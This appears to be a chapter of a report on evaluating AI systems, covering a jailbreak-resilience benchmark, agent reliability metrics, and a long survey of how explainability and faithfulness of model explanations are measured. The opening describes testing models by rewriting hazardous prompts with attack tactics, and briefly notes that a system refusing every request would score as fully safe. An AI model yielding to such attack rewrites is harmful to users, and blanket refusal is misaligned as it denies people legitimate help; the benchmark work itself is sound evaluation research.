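1. The tester sends the system 1,200 hazardous prompts from 12 categories, such as privacy and violent crimes.
2. A language model labels each response as violating or not violating the safety standard. The safe rate is the share that does not.
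3. Software rewrites every prompt using each of a set of attack tactics, and the same grader labels the new responses.
4. The tester subtracts the second safe rate from the first to get the Resilience Gap.

Across 39 text models, the average safe rate fell by about 20 percentage points under attack, from 79.89% to 60.07%. The benchmark also converts each safe rate into a grade, mostly by comparing the system's share of violating responses with that of a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share, and "Poor" means at least three times. Under attack, 29 models dropped by one grade and six by two. In a separate test of five models that accept images, the safe rate fell by about 25 percentage points.

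Like any measure of lost performance, the gap can be small because the system was already unsafe before the attack. The sexual content category had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.87%. A system that refuses every request would have a safe rate of 100% and no gap, so a buyer also needs a measure of how useful the system is.

The choice of tactics also affects the grade, because each tactic counts equally. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics had a large effect while the weakest had almost none. If two tactics each cut a safe rate from 80% to 40% and another eighteen do nothing, the average falls only to 76%, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. Goel and colleagues say that the grade does not assess risk, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

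The most serious problem is the grader, which missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses on a check set of responses to attack prompts. If those rates applied to the main test under attack, the observed violation rate of 39.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. The same rates can't apply to the ordinary prompts, because the grader would then have flagged at least 29.7% of those responses, and it flagged only 20.1%. The grader's error rates therefore differ between attack prompts and ordinary prompts, so some of the gap in violation rates between them may come from the grader and not from the models.

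Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but argue that its signal is stable enough for grading. That argument would hold if the grader's errors were the same for every system and kind of prompt. For now, the gap is more useful for tracking one system over time, with the same tactics and grader, than for choosing between vendors.

On its benchmark page, MLCommons lists version 0.5 as a draft release. The draft covers only single exchanges in English, and its published results don't name the models. MLCommons planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) instead released a method, numbered 0.7, that starts from a systematic classification of single-exchange attacks.

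### Agent reliability metrics

The jailbreak benchmark does not cover ordinary mishaps, such as a booking database that times out. The Princeton group's metrics do, and leave deliberate attacks aside. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define 12 metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | What its metrics cover | How the tester gets them |
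|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources | Runs each task five times |
| Robustness (3) | Faulty tools, changed data formats or tool interfaces, and reworded instructions | Divides accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score | Asks the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
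| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Has a language model read the record of each task |

The combined predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks but always states 90% confidence scores 0.67. If it always states 60%, it scores 0.76. Its confidence is then accurate on average, but the hospital still can't use it to decide which bookings to check.

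Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they keep safety separate because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. An agent that commits minor violations (0.25) in 4% of tasks gets the same score, though a hospital would probably much prefer the second agent.

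The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. The study also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, after dropping 24 that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. It made tools fail with a probability of 20% and used five rewordings of each instruction.

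Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models scored near the maximum for handling tool faults and changed formats. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Recent models' stated confidence levels were more accurate on average, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones.

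Scores near the maximum on tool faults may mean the faults were too easy. Rabanser and colleagues also say their tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in use. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounted for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold could have changed the results. The scores therefore apply to a model and its scaffold together, and a hospital would need to test the complete agent it plans to install.

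Rabanser and colleagues defend the extra metrics against the objection that they are redundant because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They also let testers leave out metrics that don't suit the use, since consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time.

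They also argue that the required scores should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that books 90% of appointments correctly and fails unpredictably on the rest could still save time if a receptionist approves each booking, but the hospital could not let it work unsupervised. No agreed pass mark exists for either case. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions a group that is developing a standard for evaluating the reliability of agents.

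## Deciding what an explanation is for, and testing it with people

Suppose a bank uses one model to decide on loan applications, and four people want an explanation of it.

- The developer wants to find patterns that the model should not have learned. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They had in fact died less often, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A developer can catch a rule like this only by looking at many cases.
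- The auditor wants to know whether the bank refuses some groups unfairly. This also takes a view of the whole model, including inputs such as postcode that may stand in for ethnicity.
- The loan officer has a few minutes for each application and needs to know when to overrule the model.
- The refused applicant wants to know the reason for this one refusal, and what to change or dispute. A counterfactual explanation may help, because it describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer, such as card debts below £2,000.

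A full table of the model's weights might suit the auditor, but the loan officer has no time to read it. The counterfactual might satisfy the applicant, but the auditor would learn almost nothing from it about other applicants. An explanation that helps one user can also harm another. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. An applicant would welcome that advice, but following it would make the bank's predictions less accurate.

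Explainability can't be rated high or low until someone specifies the user and the purpose. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on explainability, also starts from the objectives of different stakeholders. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, treat the target group as the benchmark for whether an explanation is comprehensible. Many tests leave the user and purpose unspecified. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that current benchmarks for heat maps can't check whether a map answers the user's question.

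### Four things that go by one name

A score for "explainability" or "interpretability", which many researchers use as synonyms, may describe any of four things:

1. The model's simplicity, such as how many inputs it uses.
2. The explanation method, meaning the program that produces explanations for any application.
3. A single explanation, such as the reasons in one applicant's refusal letter.
4. The understanding that a person ends up with.

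A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. An explanation method that works well on average can produce a misleading letter for an unusual applicant, and an applicant can misread an accurate letter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. A designer can change the number of inputs or reveal the model's weights, but finding out whether the change helps requires an experiment that measures what people then do.

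The quality of an explanation is especially easy to confuse with the quality of the model. If a letter gives an absurd reason for a refusal, the model may have used that reason, or the explanation method may have misdescribed the model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) warn in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that nobody can tell which happened by looking at the explanation. They therefore want separate scores for faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes) and plausibility (how convincing it looks to people).

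### What makes a model transparent

Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its workings. Transparency can apply at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
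- Decomposability: every input, weight and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will reach a unique solution.

A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. Mathematicians understand how a computer fits a linear credit model with 500 inputs, but no loan officer could work through the result by hand. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, but each application passes through only ten questions, so the officer could trace any one decision without understanding the whole tree.

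Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A compact network may be more transparent than a very deep tree, and a linear model's weights may mislead even when they are easy to read. In his example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

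Researchers still use this scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable, while describing interpretability as ill-defined. A depth limit is easy to check, but simulatability depends on what people can do, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no set protocol exists for measuring it. That study gave people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted correct answers.

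### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms. They think people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, a bank can't list every form of unfairness in advance, so it wants to inspect its model's reasoning. Software that sorts mail by postcode needs no explanation, because its errors do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

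They sort evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the reasons in each refusal letter |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an application and an explanation, then guess the model's decision |
| Application-grounded | Experts, on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with the explanation in front of them |

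The application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures the result the bank wants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an important baseline for it is how well people do with explanations written by other people. They consider functionally grounded scores most suitable after experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation, but they also accept these scores when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical.

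Few developers test their explanations on the real task. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% included a test with people, and 23% of those (about 5% of all the papers) used experts in the field. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) examined eleven surveys published since then and found that proxy scores still dominate. They want anyone who proposes a metric to state its level, so that readers don't draw conclusions about users from a purely technical score.

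### Twelve properties, and why they conflict

Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. For a refusal letter, they amount to these questions:

| Property | Question about the letter |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Are these the model's real reasons? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour do they cover? |
| Consistency | Would an identical application get an identical letter? |
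| Continuity | Would a nearly identical application get a similar letter? |
| Contrastivity | Does the letter show why the answer was no and not yes? |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas that people understand, such as late payments? |
| Compactness | How long is it? |
| Composition | Is the format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it state how certain the model or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit this reader's needs and knowledge? |
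| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already knows and believes? |
| Controllability | Can the reader question or correct it? |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence for plausibility.

No letter can be perfect on every property, because some of them conflict. Suppose twelve factors together took 100 points off an applicant's score, and the largest three account for 60 of them. A letter that lists only those three is short, but it leaves out 40 points, so an applicant who was 70 points below the pass mark could fix all three problems and still fail. A letter with all twelve would be complete, but few applicants would read to the end. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes. A list of all a model's parameters is entirely faithful but incomprehensible, whereas a simplified account is easy to follow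 but may mislead.

Correctness conflicts with coherence whenever the model bases its decisions on bad criteria. If it lowers people's scores for living on a particular street, a truthful letter will look absurd. The auditor needs that letter, but if the bank chooses its explanation method by asking customers which letters they find reasonable, it may well choose one that produces sensible-looking but false letters.

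Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed scores that a computer can calculate without test subjects. They found 362 publications that proposed such scores, and grouped the scores into 41 metrics. They organised these under seven desired qualities: parsimony (brevity), plausibility, coverage, fidelity (faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. This list is shorter than the list of twelve partly because some properties are hard to score without people.

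Of the 41 metrics, 18 directly measure fidelity and 12 measure plausibility, while only two measure coverage, two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues take the variety of fidelity metrics as a sign that no approach has won general acceptance. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a bank can't tell whether a fidelity score of 0.7 is good. They recommend comparing the score with those of naive or random explanations.

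### Designing a fair test

Most tests with people ask them to predict the model's answer, spot its errors, or make their own decisions with its help. Prediction suits the auditor, who has to anticipate the model, and the other two tasks suit the loan officer, who has to catch its errors and make good decisions. The applicant is better served by Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, which asks people what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

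A fair test of explanations for loan officers might run as follows:

1. The researchers choose the participants, the task and the main outcome, and register these choices before collecting any data.
2. They assign officers at random to four groups. One group works without the model, one sees only its answers, one also sees the real explanations, and one sees uninformative explanations in the same format.
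3. Every officer gets the same applications, and the model's answers are the same in every group that sees them. Some of the answers are wrong.
4. The researchers score what the officers do, and record separately how satisfied or confident they feel.
5. They compare the groups with each other and with the model working alone.

The group that sees only the model's answers is essential. If officers get 70% of decisions right alone, 78% with the model's answers and 79% with explanations as well, the explanations added one percentage point, not nine. The group given uninformative explanations shows whether people simply pay more attention when something extra is on the screen. Each officer should be in only one group, because people who see the same cases twice improve with practice.

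Small benefits take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% correct, each group has to make about 1,250 independent decisions. Decisions by the same officer are not independent, so twenty of them count for fewer than twenty independent ones. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the researchers would have to use past loans with known outcomes. That leaves out many of the applicants who most need an explanation.

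### Predicting the model's answers

Colin and colleagues used the prediction task to test six feature attribution methods that draw heat maps. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed the screening. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. While studying, some participants saw the methods' heat maps, some saw no maps, and some saw a map that had nothing to do with the model. Nobody saw maps during the test, because a map could give away the answer without helping participants understand the model.

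The study's usefulness score is

Utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them.

The three tasks gave very different results. The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds:

| Task | Without maps | With the best method | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves that lay people can't easily tell apart | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
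| Two species of fox that the model often confused | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Three methods significantly improved people's performance over the no-map group on the huskies and wolves, and three did on the leaves, but only one did on both. None helped with the foxes. People did slightly worse with the uninformative map than with no map on two of the three tasks, so attention alone doesn't explain the benefit on the first two tasks.

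Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence a model but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted ear doesn't reveal whether the model is responding to the ear's shape or its colour. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two species looked very similar. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks.

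Utility scores from different tasks are not comparable. People who saw no maps already got 75% right on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored about 1.33. The best method on the huskies and wolves scored 1.34, which no method could have reached on the leaves.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. The models' rounded predictions were the same for every ordinary apartment in the test, so only the presentation differed.

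The researchers measured how well people could simulate the model by the gap |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it. As expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the smallest gap. They also reported about a quarter of a point more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. But they followed its predictions no more closely, although most people would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model.

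The test also included two unusual apartments. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price to compare with. The other apartment was real and had two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made larger errors on its price than people who didn't, and people with no model priced it more accurately than people with one.

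Information overload probably caused the harm from visible weights. In the last experiment, that harm almost disappeared when an on-screen note said the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A bank could try both remedies with its loan officers. However, the participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the apartment's three bathrooms without the note.

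### Making better decisions

When an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, the simplest measure of its value is the difference in their accuracy with and without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the other, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and the explanations made little difference because they added little to what most people can already tell from the review. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

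*Beyond Predictions* (2025) shows why the choice of control group matters. People without an AI helper averaged 78.0% on a classification task. Those who saw the helper's decisions averaged 79.0%, and those who also saw its confidence averaged 82.5%. The last group scored significantly higher than people with no helper, but only 3.5 points of the 4.5-point difference can have come from seeing the helper's confidence. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the helper.

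Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Participants in the apartment study became more confident without changing their behaviour, while participants here performed better without reporting greater understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that many studies rely heavily on satisfaction ratings, and describes tests of users' understanding as less subjective and easier to compare between studies.

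Explanations can also be convincing without being useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations but lower with explanations written to persuade. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests persuasive text may discourage people from using their own judgement.

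The broadest recent evidence is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, those experiments may also have differed in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not claim that the explanations caused the larger gain.

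They also found that people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This figure comes from the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone. A bank that compares officers with and without the model could report a real improvement and never find out that the model did better on its own.

### Whether automatic scores predict human benefit

The evidence so far suggests that scores calculated by a program don't predict how much an explanation will help people, so these experiments are still needed. Colin and colleagues calculated a standard faithfulness score for each of their six methods by hiding the pixels that a heat map marked as important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. The score did not predict which methods helped people. On the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the least useful methods scored best.

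This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because six methods and three tasks are a small sample and the score may measure faithfulness poorly. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that hiding pixels can produce unnatural images, so a model's confidence may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the evidence the model used is gone.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and detail. Across all 85, only one metric correlated significantly with the overall rating. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in that rating. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

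The relationships also varied by topic. For example, the metric for the variety of changed features correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics and found that adding more did not reliably improve the predictions. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, they could easily have missed a modest relationship but would probably have found a strong one. Because they measured opinions rather than performance, their study doesn't show whether the metrics predict how much an explanation helps with a task.

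### The case for cheap scores, and the case against

Automatic scores are fast and repeatable. Adjusting a method's settings can easily produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. Nauta and colleagues also list objections to human tests: the results are hard to replicate or compare, online platforms often pay participants badly, and people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations. Someone who has never seen inside a model can't judge directly whether an explanation describes it correctly.

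Testing explanations with people can be inexpensive, at least for simplified tasks. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more method on one of their tasks would cost about $50. A trial with loan officers or radiologists would cost far more, and a bank could hardly repeat one after every software update.

The main argument against scores computed without user studies is that nobody has shown they predict benefit to users. Developers can also optimise for them. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many methods for generating counterfactuals already search for explanations that are plausible and close to the original case. A good score on those qualities is therefore almost guaranteed and is not independent evidence of quality.

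The scores are still useful for rejecting bad explanations. If a method gives the same heat map after someone scrambles the model's parameters, the map can't be describing the model, and we can rule it out without testing it with people. A bank could run checks like this on every version of its software and ask its loan officers to test only the few methods that pass. It would still need results from the officers before claiming that an explanation helps them.

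## Scoring whether an explanation matches the model

A refusal letter is faithful if it gives the bank model's real reasons. Checking this directly would mean comparing the letter with those reasons, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model wouldn't need the explanation. The bank has the model's full calculation, but no correct summary of it to compare with the letter.

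Testers therefore check for an effect that should follow if the explanation is faithful. If late payments were the main reason for a refusal, removing them from the application should lower the model's refusal score. Most faithfulness metrics are variations on this idea. Most of their problems come from cases where the explanation is right but the expected change doesn't happen, or where the change happens for some other reason.

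### The main formulas

Let s(x) be the model's score for the answer it gave, such as the probability of refusal, and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that read text, defined two metrics:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

An explanation that matches the model should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its score, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to keep the score up. For explanations that give every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results.

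Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a similar pair of metrics for images. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the most important to the least and plots the model's score against the share removed. If sₖ is the score after k of n steps, the area under this curve is

deletion = (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2, for k = 1 to n.

A low area is good. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

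Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.9. Removing the late payments lowers the score by 0.4, removing the debts lowers it by 0.3, and removing the short job history lowers it by 0.1. These effects add together when more than one item is removed.

| Order of importance in the explanation | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debts, job history | 0.40 | 0.60 |
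| Job history, debts, late payments | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The correct order scores better on both metrics. Readers should still check which direction counts as good in a given paper, since Gipiškis and Kurasova describe a high deletion score as desirable.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the numbers. If φⱼ is the attribution for feature j, and I is a change to the input, then

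infidelity = average over I of [Σⱼ φⱼIⱼ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]².

The first term is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the second is the change that occurs. If the attribution predicts a fall of 0.3 and the score falls by 0.1, the squared error is 0.04. A perfect explanation has an error of zero. The tester has to choose which input changes to average over, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

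Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation itself changes when the input barely does:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A low max-sensitivity is usually desirable, since two nearly identical applicants should get similar letters. But a program that sends everyone the same letter gets a perfect score of zero. Testers also estimate the maximum from random samples, so they can miss the worst case, just as an attack on a model can.

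An explanation may also change between similar inputs because the model's behavior changes. If the model treats two similar applicants very differently, faithful explanations of those decisions have to differ too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore argues for measuring an explanation method's stability independently of the model's robustness. It objects to the common assumption that a model treats two inputs as similar whenever they look alike or have similar values.

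### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose a model refuses anyone who has late payments or a past bankruptcy. Its score is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. An applicant has both, and the letter correctly names late payments as a reason. Removing them changes nothing, because the bankruptcy alone still leads to a refusal:

comprehensiveness = 1 − 1 = 0.

The letter scores as badly as one that cites the applicant's phone number as the reason. But its sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is a perfect score.

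Infidelity can go wrong in the same way. An attribution that gives each record 0.5 predicts that removing one record will lower the model's score by 0.5. If the tester removes one record at a time, the model's score doesn't change, so this attribution's infidelity is 0.25. An attribution that gives both records zero has an infidelity of 0, the best possible, even though it implies that neither record mattered. If the tester removes both records together, the even split has an infidelity of 0 and the attribution of zeros has an infidelity of 1.

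Real models often have this kind of redundancy. In the chest X-ray study, many regions of the image indicated which hospital it came from. Deleting the metal token might therefore hardly change the network's answer, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network had not used the token.

### Important compared with what?

Nobody can remove a person's income from an application without putting some other value in its place. That value is the baseline, and it can decide which feature looks more important. Take the model

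f = 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3.

| Baseline | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | b |
| a = 0, b = 2.5 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | a |

Both rows are correct. The first compares the case with a baseline in which both features are zero, and the second compares it with a baseline in which b is already 2.5. If the explanation method uses one baseline and the metric uses the other, a correct explanation will get a bad score.

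The tester's choice of changes can also favour a particular method. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known attribution methods each achieve the best possible infidelity for some choice of changes. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best method is the gradient of the model's score. For another choice, it is SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with square patches as the changes, an explanation they had optimised for square patches scored best at 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and 15.99 for the gradient. That result confirms their mathematics but doesn't show that their explanation would do best under other changes.

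American lending rules, which require lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, offer some guidance on the baseline. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the official interpretation gives two acceptable comparisons: the average applicant at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average of all applicants. A bank could use either as its baseline, though the two may produce different reasons for the same refusal.

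### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Hiding pixels produces unnatural images, as noted earlier, and the same objection applies to any metric that removes features. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may confidently label an oval patch of a photograph on a plain grey background as a balloon. For insertion, they reduced the problem by starting from a blurred image. For deletion, they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

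Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so the first network must have failed largely because it had never seen such images. A method could therefore score well on a deletion test by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look especially strange.

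Their remedy is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each level.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The faster it falls as more pixels go, the better the ranking.

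The first test of this method used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The worst possible ranking puts those four last. Without retraining, removing features in this order still made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

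On real photographs, the three basic attribution methods in the study did no better than a random ranking. Two variants that combined many noisy estimates, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback of retraining, which is that the new networks are not the one the explanation was about. ROAR measures how much information about the right answer the highlighted pixels contained, and the original network may have used only some of it. Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundant reasons. If late payments and bankruptcy always occur together, a model retrained without late payments will rely on bankruptcy, and its accuracy won't fall.

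ROAR also gives better scores to blurrier heat maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heat maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the improvement to this bias. A likely reason for the bias is that a blurry map removes whole patches, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a network can use to guess the missing ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of the leading methods.

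ROAD, a newer test, avoids retraining. According to *H-Sets* (2026), it fills in the removed pixels by linear imputation with added noise, which makes the altered images less unnatural for the original model. However, Song and colleagues found the same association with blur in ROAD. Other researchers fill the gaps with a generative model, which can produce very natural images. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that the tester then can't precisely control what replaces the missing features. It also warns of bias if the replacement differs from the baseline that the explanation assumed, as in the example of 2a + b.

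### Do explanations and metrics agree?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test of scrambling a model's parameters to see whether its heat maps change. Several methods still produced the same maps. The paper's other check trains a network on randomly assigned labels.

Yeh and colleagues repeated the first check on a large ImageNet network, randomising only its last layer. For four common methods, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was between 0.10 and 0.18, so all four passed. When they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, as many heat maps do, the correlation rose to between 0.57 and 0.62. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how its map is drawn. A pass is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because even meaningless numbers calculated from the parameters would probably change too.

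A bank might hope to settle the matter by running several explanation methods and trusting what they agree on. They often don't agree. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), compared explanations of the same prediction by measures such as

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k,

and found that popular methods frequently conflicted. If one method's three main reasons are debts, income and age, and another's are debts, postcode and job history, their agreement is 1/3.

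Agreement between methods wouldn't prove much either, because they may all be wrong in the same way. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, still count it as a good sign, but they would first require each method to give consistent results across relevantly related cases.

Metrics conflict as well. DeYoung and colleagues tested explanations of a model that judged film reviews:

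| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Agreement with people's choices (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, the model's own internal weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME, a simple model fitted near the input | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The gradient scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. LIME scored best on both, but the words it picked matched the evidence people had marked much less closely than attention's did. The random row gives a baseline for the other scores, so a comprehensiveness of 0.142 can be compared with the 0.058 that random words get.

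*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heat maps score better on deletion, while spread-out ones score better on insertion. A developer who reports only one measure can therefore choose the one that favours their product.

Shanklin and colleagues built an example in which three metrics each rank a different explanation of the same answer highest. The model has four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

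| Attributions | Two main features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

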